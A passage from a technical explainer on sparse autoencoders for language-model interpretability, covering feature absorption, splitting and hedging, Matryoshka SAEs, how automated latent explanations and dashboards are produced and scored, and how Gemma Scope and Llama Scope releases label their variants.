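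They then tested whether the model uses this contribution. Setting latent 1085 to zero at "short" sharply reduced the model's preference for "S" as the answer, but had no significant effect when they first removed the probe's direction from the latent.

#### Why absorption lowers the penalty

The proof in *A is for Absorption* needs only two perpendicular features. Let "starts with S" point along (1, 0) and "short" along (0, 1). The token "sand" is then (1, 0), and the token "short", which has both features, is (1, 1). Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the degree of absorption, and give the SAE two latents without biases:

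| Latent | Encoder row | Decoder column |
|---|---|---|
| "starts with S" | (1, −δ) | (1, 0) |
| "short" | (0, 1) | (δ, 1) |

On "sand", the first latent fires at 1 and the second at 0, which gives the right answer. On "short", the first fires at 1 − δ and the second at 1, so the reconstruction is

(1 − δ) × (1, 0) + 1 × (δ, 1) = (1, 1)

This is exact for every δ. The L1 penalty on "short" is the sum of the two strengths, 2 − δ. If "short" makes up a share p of tokens and other words starting with S make up a share r, the average penalty is p(2 − δ) + r, which falls as δ rises. At δ = 1, the "starts with S" latent no longer fires on "short".

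The proof lets the second decoder column grow longer than 1, which L1 SAE training normally prevents. Fixing the column's length at 1 makes little difference. The "short" latent then has to fire at √(1 + δ²), and the total activation on "short" still falls from 2 to 1.41. If the penalty instead counts active latents, it doesn't fall until δ reaches 1, when two active latents become one.

Absorption can be partial because real features vary in strength. In a toy SAE trained on data with this variation, the general latent fired at 1.00 when its feature appeared alone and at 0.22 when the specific feature was also present. When both features were present but the general feature's strength dropped to 0.75, its latent did not fire. Dashboards and explanations rely on the strongest examples, so they probably omit partly absorbed cases even though the latent fires on them.

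#### How often it happens

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues first find the latent or latents that track a given letter. They then look for words that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of those latents, and estimate which other latent has the largest effect on the spelling. A word counts as absorbed if that latent's cosine similarity with the probe is above 0.025 and its effect exceeds the next-largest by at least 1.0 in the model's raw output scores. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly.

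Among the Gemma Scope SAEs with 16k and 65k latents, wider and sparser SAEs had higher absorption rates. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) put the highest mean rates at about 0.35. They also note that Chanin and colleagues set the thresholds by hand, gave no estimate of false positives and tested only first letters. But the method also misses partial absorption and words that several latents absorb together. It stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to a later token. The rates are useful for comparing SAEs, but they don't measure how often a typical label on Neuronpedia fails.

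For someone reusing explanations, absorption is worse than splitting. The label "starts with S", carried from a narrow SAE to a wide one, is right about most words and wrong about a scattered few. The dashboard can't reveal these exceptions because it shows only where the latent fires. Matching latents by decoder direction can't reveal them either. In the proof, the "starts with S" latent has the same decoder column at every δ, so its cosine with the unabsorbed version is exactly 1. The label "short" leaves out the spelling information its latent also carries, so a user who removes that latent to suppress the word "short" also removes some of the model's information about the word's first letter.

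### Why optimal dictionaries break up hierarchies

The proof above compares only one family of dictionaries. Dorrell shows more generally that an optimal L1 dictionary never contains both a general latent and a specific one that fires only when the general one does, unless the two have the same direction.

A dictionary might have one latent for "dog" and another for "labrador". Whenever both fire, the labrador latent could carry some of the dog direction, which would let the dog latent fire less. Because every labrador is a dog, this change would lower the sparsity penalty without harming reconstruction. A dictionary that keeps both latents intact therefore isn't at a minimum of the training loss.

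A dictionary can become stable in two ways. In splitting, each breed gets its own latent and the general "dog" latent disappears. In absorption, the "dog" latent remains but is active only for dogs whose breed has no latent of its own. Both produce latents that are never active together, and Dorrell treats absorption as splitting with one leftover category.

Dorrell tested the theory on an SAE for GPT-2 Small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents on text similar to the SAE's training data, but did find violations on French and German Wikipedia and on code. For example, one latent fires on French loan words in English text, but on French Wikipedia it fires so widely that it is active whenever a grammatical latent for words like "as" is active. An explanation can therefore become inaccurate on new text even when the model and the SAE stay the same.

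Splitting is therefore weak evidence about the model. If a wide SAE has no "base64" latent, the model may still represent base64 as a single thing, because the training objective would have split that latent anyway. Finding three narrower latents also doesn't show that the model makes the finer distinction. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues drew artificial data from two overlapping clusters, so the correct number of features was two. Over a wide range of penalty weights, a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower combined loss than the best dictionary with two. In GPT-2 Small, Makelov and colleagues found a simple binary property spread over at least ten latents, most of which fired on small sets of prompts with no obvious theme. Testing whether split latents play different roles in the model's computation would settle the matter,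 but Shi and colleagues found no study showing that they do in the GPT-2 case.

Splitting also has no natural stopping point at any practical width. In Dorrell's theory, a wide enough dictionary can minimize the loss with one latent per data point, though points in the same direction from the bias can share one. Adding latents stops lowering the loss only once the reconstruction error on every data point is at or below the sparsity coefficient λ.

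### Composition and the search for canonical units

If SAEs of every width converged on the same units, people could write each explanation once and reuse it everywhere. Leask and colleagues call such units canonical and require the set to be unique and complete, and each unit to be atomic, meaning it has no smaller parts. They tested completeness and atomicity.

#### Stitching

Stitching tests an SAE's completeness by inserting a latent from a wider SAE into a narrower one and measuring the reconstruction error. A latent that lowers the error is called novel, because it adds information the narrower SAE was missing. If the error rises, the narrower SAE already represented that information and now adds it twice, so the latent is called a reconstruction latent.

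Testing every combination would take too long, so the wider SAE's latents were sorted by their highest decoder cosine similarity with any latent in the narrow SAE. A latent counted as novel if this value was below 0.7, or below 0.4 for a pair of Gemma Scope SAEs with 16k and 32k latents. When the GPT-2 Small SAE grew from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 of the 1,536 were novel. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbour in the narrow SAE has a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. By contrast, a pair of latents with a similarity of 0.99 fired strongly on the same inputs.

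When Leask and colleagues added novel latents to the narrow SAE, L0 rose. Reconstruction latents had to replace related latents in the narrow SAE, and these swaps lowered L0 on average because the wide SAE represents the same information with fewer active latents. By alternating the two steps, they turned the 768-latent SAE into the 12,288-latent one in stages, and the error fell on average at each step.

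An explanation has a good chance of carrying over when two latents match nearly perfectly, while a novel latent has no earlier explanation to reuse. The cases in between are difficult, and some that looked like splits turned out not to be.

#### Latents made of several others

Some reconstruction latents had high cosines with more than one latent in the narrow SAE. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of coloured shapes. A narrow SAE might have three latents for colours and three for shapes, and use two at a time. A wide SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination, and use one at a time. Unlike "dog" and "labrador", "blue" and "square" are independent, so either can appear without the other. Combining them still lowers the L1 penalty. If the two directions are perpendicular and both features have strength 1, the penalty is 2 with separate latents and 1.41 with a single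 "blue square" latent.

A user who reuses the label "blue" for the wide SAE's "blue square" latent will wrongly expect it to fire on blue circles. The wide SAE may have no latent that fires on everything blue.

By the same arithmetic, the cosine threshold can misclassify compositions as novel. An equal mix of two perpendicular directions has a cosine of 0.71 with each, just above the 0.7 threshold, but an equal mix of three has a cosine of only 0.58. A "large blue square" latent would therefore count as novel even though it contains nothing new. Latents below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, but some of the 657 could be such compositions.

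Leask and colleagues broke the latents of a GPT-2 SAE into parts by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on their decoder directions. The original SAE has 49,152 latents and the meta-SAE has 2,304 meta-latents, about four of which are active for each latent. The latent for "Einstein" breaks down into science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities. The meta-latents resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width to the meta-SAE, which fits the idea that the latents of wide SAEs are made up of those found in narrow ones.

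The meta-SAE explains about 55% of the variance among the latents' decoder directions. Given explanations of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Shi and colleagues point out that the meta-SAE reconstructs decoder weights and involves no tests on activations or interventions. The breakdown of "Einstein" therefore describes the SAE's dictionary, and it is unknown whether the model assembles Einstein from those parts.

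Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete set of atomic units and advise users to try several widths and pick the one that suits their task. They tested two small models and didn't include the very wide SAEs in which composition might be most common.

### Hedging in narrow SAEs

Narrow SAEs have problems too. An SAE with fewer latents than the model has features must leave some features without a latent, and *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that its latents pick up parts of those features. The result looks like the mixing that a low L0 causes, but here the missing features have no latent at all.

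Their simplest model has two perpendicular features, f1 and f2, and an SAE with a single latent. When f2 appeared only alongside f1, in 20% of f1's occurrences, the latent learned f1 plus a component of f2 about a quarter as large. The previous section's calculation, which showed why mixing lowers the error, gives a similar value of 0.2 for a feature that is always excluded.

A stronger L1 penalty doesn't remove this mixing, because the latent already fires whenever f2 is present, so including f2 doesn't make it fire more often. The penalty also doesn't help if f2 is less likely to appear when f1 is present, in which case the latent gains a negative component of f2 instead. A stronger penalty can help when the features are only weakly and positively correlated.

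Chanin and colleagues measured hedging by widening SAEs trained on layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2b. They added 64 latents to each SAE and continued training. They also trained the original SAE for the same number of extra tokens, to separate the effect of the new latents from that of the training. If the old latents had been carrying parts of features that the new ones now represent, they should lose those parts, and their decoder directions should shift along the new latents' directions by more than chance. The directions shifted this way at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, and by far the most at 4,096 and below. L0 had only a minor effect by comparison.

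Part of the decline with width may come from how the measure is calculated. Adding 64 latents enlarges an SAE with 128 latents by half, but one with 65,536 by only 0.1%. The new latents can take over only a limited number of missing features, and the measure averages their effect over all the old latents. The exact shape of the curve is therefore less informative than the fact that no SAE reached zero.

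In one case, the researchers added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192, and it learned to fire on links to CSS files (which control a web page's appearance) in HTML code. The old latent that changed the most, which responds to "rel", an HTML attribute found mainly in such links, lost part of the CSS direction. The label "rel attribute" would probably fit the old latent both before and after, but adding its direction from the narrower SAE to the model would push the model towards CSS more strongly. Hedging tends to affect reused explanations in this way. They may still describe a latent's strongest examples well even though its effect on the model differs between widths.

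Shi and colleagues note that a model can itself merge correlated features into one direction, in which case a latent that mixes them describes the model correctly. Shifts like those above therefore don't show whether a narrow SAE is wrong or has reproduced a mixture already present in the model.

### Matryoshka SAEs

General latents in a wide SAE fail to fire on some inputs they should cover, while latents in a narrow SAE often mix several concepts. Bussmann and colleagues tried to get both levels of detail from one dictionary. Their Matryoshka SAE reconstructs each activation x five times, using the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720, and all 65,536 latents. The main part of the loss is the sum of the squared errors ‖x − x̂_m‖² over the five sizes, where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents. This method varies how much of the dictionary is available to each reconstruction,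 whereas HierarchicalTopK, from the previous section, varies how many latents are active.

The "short" example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest group contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent. When the "starts with S" latent fires on "short", the group reconstructs (1, 0) instead of (1, 1), a squared error of 1. If it stays silent, as absorption requires, the error rises to 2, so absorption now increases this group's reconstruction error even though it improves sparsity.

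Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for a Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, both at an L0 of 40 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. (The 0.49 is higher than the survey's 0.35 because it comes from different SAEs.) The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one latent per first letter, compared with three for the BatchTopK SAE, and its explanations scored about as well. As width increased from 4k to 16k to 65k, Matryoshka SAEs held steady or improved on almost every measure, while other designs often got worse.

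Matryoshka SAEs had slightly poorer reconstruction (70% of variance explained instead of 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. Some of their reported gains also rest on questionable measures. They did especially well on two tests of whether latents isolate single concepts, but according to Shi and colleagues, an audit of those tests found that a dictionary with exactly correct values ranked below 11 of 35 trained ones. The absorption result is more convincing because the gap is large and the mechanism predicts it.

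A less visible drawback is hedging. The first 2,048 latents have to work as a narrow SAE, so they pick up parts of features that later latents represent. In the example, tilting the "starts with S" latent towards "short" lowers the small group's error. Chanin and colleagues observed that hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it, so they gave each group's error its own weight. In a toy model with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group made the two effects cancel almost exactly. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2b, making each group's weight about 0.75 times that of the next larger group outperformed both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several tests, but not all. Chanin and colleagues also show that one weight per group can't always correct every latent.

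With this nested design, one set of explanations covers all five widths. After training, whether a latent fires depends on its own encoder and a fixed cut-off, so it fires on the same text whether the user keeps the first 2,048 latents or all 65,536. But the developer chose the group sizes, and Shi and colleagues caution that a hierarchy imposed in this way isn't evidence that the model uses the same one. The shared explanations also apply only within a single SAE. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents will appear in another training run or at another sparsity level.

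## How dashboards and explanations are made and scored

An explanation is based mainly on the texts where a latent fires most strongly. L0 and width affect which texts those are, so they affect the explanation. They also affect the scores people use to decide whether to trust it.

### From text to label

Latent 7260 in one of the Gemma Scope SAEs has a fairly typical page on Neuronpedia. The SAE covers the residual stream at layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B and has 16,384 latents and an L0 of 119. Its dashboard uses 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens, from a copy of the Pile, a large public text collection.

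The first step is to run every prompt through the model as far as layer 28, apply the SAE's encoder, and store which latents fire on each token and how strongly. Small differences in how this is done can ruin the result. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, recomputed the activations of a GPT-2 Small SAE on excerpts stored by Neuronpedia. The new values had a median correlation with the stored ones of 0.98 when the input included the special token that marks the beginning of a text, and 0.08 when it didn't.

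The stored activations give the firing frequency. Latent 7260 fires on 0.266% of tokens, or about 8,400 tokens in a corpus of this size. This is roughly a third of its SAE's average of 0.73% (119/16,384). The software then sorts the firings by strength and keeps the strongest with some surrounding text.

The software finds the promoted tokens without using any text. It multiplies the latent's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final state into a score for every possible next token. For latent 7260, the highest-scoring tokens are "altogether" (0.89) and "entirely" (0.88), followed by "entire" and "than" (both 0.61), then the Polish words for "than" and "completely". The calculation skips all the layers after layer 28, so it only roughly indicates how the latent affects the model's output.

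Finally, an explainer model gets this material and writes a phrase. One common method, which OpenAI researchers introduced for neurons in 2023, lists the tokens of the top examples next to their activation strengths. A newer Neuronpedia method, judging by its name, adds the promoted tokens. The page for latent 7260 has three explanations:

- "concepts related to differences and variations", by GPT-4o mini with the older method
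- "preceding 'different'", by Gemini 2.0 Flash with the newer one
- "different and other things", by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, also with the newer one

These lead to different predictions. The first suggests that the latent fires on words such as "varied" or "unlike", and the second that it fires on whatever comes just before "different". The promoted tokens point to the word "different" itself, since "altogether", "entirely" and "than" can all follow it. If the latent fired one token earlier, it should promote "different", but that word isn't among its top ten promoted tokens. All three phrases describe the same latent in the same SAE, so explanations can disagree even before anyone applies them to another variant.

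### What L0 and width change

If a developer built dashboards for two Gemma Scope 2 SAEs from a corpus of this size, the average latent would fire 28,800 times in the SAE with width 16k and L0 150, and 30 times in the one with width 1m and L0 10. The twelve strongest examples would make up 0.04% of the first latent's firings and 40% of the second's.

The top examples are therefore a fairly complete record of a typical latent's activations in the wide, sparse SAE, but only a tiny sample of the strongest ones in the other SAE. But 30 is an average, and a latent that fires on one token in a million would have about three examples. An explainer could easily mistake a coincidence among them for a pattern.

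L0 also affects how many of a latent's firings are weak. Raising k on a TopK SAE adds weaker firings, so an explanation based on the latent's strongest examples covers a smaller part of what it does. Weak firings are also harder to describe. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that test accuracy could be up to 20% higher on a latent's strongest examples than on its weakest.

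They also checked whether a latent's meaning changes with how strongly it activates. They gave Llama 3.1 70B five texts that all activated the same latent, four at one level of strength and one at another, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. With four of the strongest examples and one of the weakest, the model succeeded 51% of the time. With four of the weakest and one of the strongest, it did worse than guessing. For many latents, the strong and weak examples differ in ways a reader can notice, and a dashboard of top examples leaves out the weak ones.

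### Detection scoring, step by step

*SAEBench*, a set of eight tests by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, includes a widely used form of detection scoring. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, describe the steps for one latent:

1. Cut 29 windows of 21 tokens from the corpus. Twelve surround the latent's strongest activations, seven come from weaker activations (with stronger ones more likely to be picked), and ten are random.
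2. Show an explainer model ten of the strongest windows and five of the weaker ones, with the active tokens in brackets, and ask for a short description.
3. Shuffle the four remaining activating windows together with the ten random ones, and remove the brackets. Give a judge model the description and ask which of the 14 windows activate the latent.
4. Count a window as activating if any of its tokens exceeds 1% of the latent's strongest activation. The score is the share of the 14 windows that the judge gets right.

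If none of the random windows activates the latent, a judge that picks no windows scores 10 out of 14, or 71%. A score of 80% is therefore only about 9 percentage points better than picking nothing.

Width and L0 can change the difficulty of this test. At width 16k and L0 150, the average latent fires in up to 19% of random 21-token windows. One or two of the ten random windows may therefore count as activating, probably because of a weak firing that the description doesn't cover. At width 1m and L0 10, the figure is 0.02%, so the random windows are almost always true negatives. This could account for some of the difference in scores between such SAEs.

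Some other studies report F1 instead of accuracy, and others use only top examples as positives. Two related methods work token by token. In fuzzing, the judge receives a text with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. In simulation, a model predicts the latent's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real strengths.

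### Why a high score can go with low precision

Suppose a judge flags 90% of the texts that activate a latent and 5% of the texts that don't. On a test with equal numbers of both, the judge is right 92.5% of the time, and about 95% of the texts it flags do activate the latent.

Now suppose the latent fires on 0.1% of texts, or 100 out of 100,000. The judge flags 90 of those 100 and 4,995 of the other 99,900. Only 90 of its 5,085 flags are right, which is a precision of 1.8%.

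A rate of 0.1% is realistic, since the average latent at width 1m and L0 10 fires 30 times and so can appear in at most 0.12% of the 24,576 prompts. Latent 7260 could appear in up to 34% of them. If it appears in 20%, the same judge has a precision of 82%. Explanations with identical detection scores can therefore differ greatly in precision between variants, just because one latent is rarer.

Low precision means that most texts that seem to fit an explanation don't activate the latent, usually because the explanation is too broad. The explanation "Concepts related to differences and variations" could pass a test against random text even if the latent fires only on the word "different", because ten random windows are unlikely to contain many other words about difference. For a latent that fires on 0.1% of texts, even 50% precision requires a false-alarm rate below 0.09%. Ten random windows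 can't establish a rate that low, because a judge with a 5% false-alarm rate would still make no mistakes on them about 60% of the time.

The same weakness hides absorption. A judge who trusts the label "starts with S" will wrongly predict that the feature fires on an absorbed word such as "short", but only if the test includes that word.

### Do sparser or wider SAEs score better?

McDougall and colleagues report that L0 and width had no significant effect on interpretability scores in Gemma Scope 2, at least for the residual-stream SAEs on Gemma 3 1B. But Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 SAEs and found that lower L0 often improved scores and that scores generally rose with width. Wang and colleagues used the same scoring method on 90 of their own SAEs and also found the highest scores at low L0.

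*CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) scores SAEs without a judge model. It uses 5,000 pairs of stories written by GPT-4.1. The two stories in each pair share a subject but differ in perspective or context. For each pair, one score is the largest difference between the two stories in any latent's average activation. A second score is the largest deviation of any latent's activation from its average over all the pairs. In a test of 15 JumpReLU SAEs, wider ones scored higher.

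| Comparison | SAEs | L0 | Width | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 1B, JumpReLU | release targets 10 to 150 | release widths 16k to 1m | No significant effect of either |
| Balagansky and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, TopK and BatchTopK | 32 and 128 | 65k | Lower scores at 128 |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, seven types | 20 to 1,000 | 4k to 65k | Lower L0 often better, wider generally better |
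| Wang and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Qwen 2.5 3B, five types | about 50 to 820 | 16k | Best at low L0 |
| Gulko and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, JumpReLU | not controlled | 4k to 65k | Wider better |

Some of the disagreement comes from the range of L0. Both Karvonen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues tested L0 values far above those in Gemma Scope 2, so a decline that mostly sets in above 150 would not show up in Gemma Scope 2. The difference in range can't explain the drop between 32 and 128 in ordinary TopK SAEs, though, because both values are within Gemma Scope 2's range.

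Training is a more likely reason for the flatter trend in McDougall and colleagues' results. They found that latents which fire more often are slightly less interpretable, and a higher L0 means more firing. But they used Matryoshka training and added a penalty on very frequent latents, which can eliminate every latent that fires on more than 10% of tokens. The TopK SAEs had no such penalty. Removing the less interpretable latents could easily flatten a trend that ordinary SAEs still have. The scoring also differed, since McDougall and colleagues showed their explainer both texts on which a latent fires and texts on which it does not, which should help it write narrower explanations. Nobody has scored both sets of SAEs with one method, so this remains a guess.

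CE-Bench supports the others less than it seems to. Its final score adds the two activation scores and subtracts a quarter of the SAE's sparsity term, which penalizes SAEs with more active latents, so the formula itself produces part of any trend with L0. The 65k SAEs in the width test had the lowest sparsity terms, which also raised their scores. Gulko and colleagues chose the weight of a quarter because it gave the best agreement with SAEBench, raising the rank correlation from 0.55 to 0.71, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. Each activation score also depends on the best latent for a story pair, and a wider SAE has more chances to contain one good latent even if its typical latent is no better.

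The rise in explanation scores with width in SAEBench looks more solid, but it probably reflects a change in what the latents represent. A label such as "digits in base64" is easier to write and test than one for a latent that mixes several things. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption in the same SAEs got worse with width, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. So a wider SAE can have better-scoring explanations but also more latents with unexplained gaps.

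### How much of a score comes from the test itself

A detection score from 14 windows is noisy from sampling error alone. If a judge would get 85% of windows right in the long run, its score on 14 windows has a standard error of almost 10 percentage points. Averaged over 1,000 such latents, the standard error falls to 0.3 points. The average score for a whole SAE can thus be quite steady even when the scores of individual latents are noisy.

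van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much they jump. They used SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and sampled up to about 250 latents in each experiment. They changed one part of the pipeline at a time: the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the explainer model, or the wording of the explanation. Then they calculated the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. A value of 1 means that every latent keeps its score, and values below 0.5 count as poor. For detection scores, the results were as follows.

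| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Random draw of examples | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Explainer model | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Detection was the most stable of the four scoring methods in the audit, while fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording changed. But under a new random draw, the ten latents with the highest detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict. The average detection score on Pythia-160M varied less, staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four very different corpora.

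Some of the difference in scores between corpora is expected, because a latent for programming syntax should score differently on code and on Wikipedia. But scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both general text. The explanations remained similar in meaning while their scores changed, so comparing the explanations doesn't reveal the instability.

The audit also compared these effects with the effect of the SAE's architecture, using BatchTopK, Matryoshka and standard ReLU SAEs. Architecture accounted for at most 11% of the variance in any score, and the corpus accounted for 50% of the variance in that same score. On Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores.

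This comparison is a little unfair to the SAEs. Many of the pipeline effects are noise in the scores of individual latents, and comparisons between SAEs usually average over latents, which can remove that noise. The audit also kept k at 160 for its BatchTopK SAEs, so it doesn't measure the effect of L0. Its clearest lesson is that when one latent's explanation scores higher than another's, repeating the test with new examples could easily reverse the order.

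### Scoring data that gives the answer away

Chen's audit found a different problem, mostly in fuzzing, where the position of the marks could give away the answer. In 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random latents of a GPT-2 Small SAE, the activating examples were 17-token excerpts cut around the token with the strongest activation, so that token was exactly in the middle in 91.3% of them. The non-activating examples had marks on randomly chosen tokens, almost never the middle one. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token had a mark, without reading the explanation or the text, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the real scoring.

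The stored runs don't include the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the scoring code, with some guesswork about its version. If the marks on the negative examples were in different random positions, the middle-token rule would drop to 0.880. A second shortcut, counting the marks, doesn't depend on their positions. The code put an average of 3.6 marks on negative examples and 1.9 on positive ones, and a rule based only on this count scored 0.969. In 27 newer runs for 12 Gemma Scope latents, the excerpts were longer and the peak could fall anywhere in them. The middle-token rule was nearly useless on these runs, but the counting rule scored 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models.

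The number of marks depends on how many tokens in an excerpt activate the latent, which probably changes with L0. This shortcut may therefore be stronger in some variants of the same SAE than in others, though Chen didn't test this.

SAEBench's detection test has no marks in its scoring windows, so neither rule applies to it. A different flaw can affect any scoring method that uses delphi, a popular open-source library for writing and scoring explanations. Chen found that 10 of the 50 test examples for every latent had already been given to the explainer because of a repeated random seed.

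Judges do not necessarily exploit the shortcuts. The middle-token cue and the correct answer disagreed on only 16 items per judge, and the judges rarely followed the cue on those. The evidence for the counting cue is unclear. Chen also ran simulation scoring on 49 latents with Jev, a commercial model that picks from fixed answer options. The average score fell from 0.48 on Neuronpedia's excerpts to 0.33 on text cut at random positions. The ranking of the latents stayed fairly similar (rank correlation 0.73), and Chen's preregistered test did not show that the shortcut reordered them.

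When Chen shuffled the explanations between latents, Jev's score on the randomly cut text fell to 0.013. This is good evidence that the scores depend on the explanations, and it gives a baseline for interpreting a score of 0.33.

### Scoring without an explanation

A poor score can mean that the latent has no coherent pattern or that the explainer described a coherent latent badly. Paulo and Belrose tried to separate these two cases with a test that uses no explanation. A judge sees five short texts, four that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and has to pick the intruder. All four activating texts come from the same tenth of the latent's range of activation strengths. Each text has highlighted tokens, and the intruder has about as many as the others, which should prevent the judge from finding it by counting highlights.

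The two authors did the test themselves on 56 latents from SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time with the strongest examples. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and about one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs, though latents were generally a little easier for people to understand than for the model.

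Fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the human results, compared with 0.50 for detection scores. Fuzzing therefore matched human judgement better in this audit, although it was the least stable method in van der Ben and colleagues' audit. The samples are small, and stability is different from agreement with human judgement. A test's scores can vary from one run to the next and still track something real on average. The fuzzing scores may also have benefited from marks of the kind Chen describes.

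Intruder detection would suit comparing variants, since it removes the explainer's influence. Paulo and Belrose used only k = 32, so they have no results on the effect of L0. The test also can't show whether a label is right, because it doesn't use labels.

### Does a good score predict useful steering?

Wang and colleagues also tested how well each SAE's latents work for steering. A judge model rated each steered text from 0 to 2 for whether it contained the intended concept, stayed relevant to the instruction and read fluently. Across the 90 SAEs, the interpretability and steering scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.30, which means that in a random pair, the SAE with the better interpretability score also steers better about 65% of the time.

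The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for an L0 of about 50. It fell to 0.18 at 160 and 320, and was slightly negative at 520 and 820. Each level has only 15 SAEs, and only the result at 50 is statistically significant. The steering test also seems to take its target concepts from the automatically written explanations. If so, a wrong explanation would lower both scores, which would account for some of the correlation.

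Steering worked much better with latents chosen by their effect on the model than with all latents. Wang and colleagues amplified each latent and measured how much the model's confidence in its top next token changed. Keeping the latents with the largest changes raised the average steering score on Gemma-2-2B from 0.13 to 0.33. An SAE's interpretability score did not predict how much it gained from this selection (a correlation of −0.07). Because they measured gains as percentages, SAEs that steered badly at first had more room to improve, so this doesn't prove that interpretability is irrelevant to steering. Still, the earlier sections would suggest a weak link, since a latent can fire on easily described texts while its decoder direction mixes in other features.

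### Equal scores for different latents

All of these scores apply to a single SAE and measure either how well an explanation fits the latent whose examples produced it or how much those examples have in common. Because the order of the latents is arbitrary, good scores in two variants don't show that the same index refers to the same feature in both.

A detection score measures how well an explanation fits its own latent's examples. Latent 7260 in the SAE with an L0 of 119 and latent 7260 in a sparser variant could therefore both score 0.9 even if the first latent's explanation is about the word "different" and the second's is about German verbs.

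## How releases label their variants and how explanations get attached to the wrong one

To find the right page for a latent, a user has to match the model, layer, site, width and L0 before the index. The names people copy between notebooks, papers and websites often leave out L0, so it is easy to match everything else and still read about a different latent.

### What the releases contain

Lieberum and colleagues count more than 400 SAEs in the main Gemma Scope release, treating each combination of model, layer, site and width as one. Counting each combination's sparsity levels separately brings the total to over 2,000, or roughly five SAEs per combination. Gemma Scope 2 covers five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each with a base model trained only to predict text and a chat model that Google trained further to follow instructions. Llama Scope has 256 SAEs for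 a single base model.

| Release and model | Widths at every layer | Extra widths at some layers | Sparsity levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 2B base | 16k, 65k | 32k, 131k, 262k and 524k at layer 12; 1m at layers 5, 12 and 19 | Several, at uneven L0 values |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 9B base | 16k, 131k | 32k, 65k, 262k and 524k at layer 20; 1m at layers 9, 20 and 31 | Several, at uneven L0 values |
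| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 27B base | None | 131k at layers 10, 22 and 34 | Several, at uneven L0 values |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 9B chat | None | 16k and 131k at layers 9, 20 and 31 | Several, at uneven L0 values |
| Gemma Scope 2, ten Gemma 3 models | 16k, 262k | 65k and 1m at four layers | Targets of 10 and 100 at every layer; 10, 50 and 150 at the four layers |
| Llama Scope, Llama-3.1-8B base | 32k, 131k | None | One |

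Both Gemma releases have SAEs for all three sites (attention output, MLP output and residual stream) at every layer. The extra widths in Gemma Scope are only for the residual stream. Llama Scope has 256 SAEs, one for each combination of 32 layers, four positions and two widths, so its users can't confuse two SAEs that differ only in L0.

The same width can also have different names. The table follows Gemma Scope's folder names, which drop everything after the thousands, so 65,536 becomes 65k. Gemma Scope 2's model cards use units of 1,024, so 65k appears there as 64k and 262k as 256k.

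The SAEs with widths from 16k to 524k at layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model form a series for studying feature splitting. Lieberum and colleagues trained them with matching sparsity coefficients, but their L0 values may still differ. The series excludes the 1m SAEs because they were trained with a different range of coefficients. Comparing widths therefore requires choosing whether to hold the coefficient or L0 constant, and the folder names show only L0.

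### Names that leave out L0

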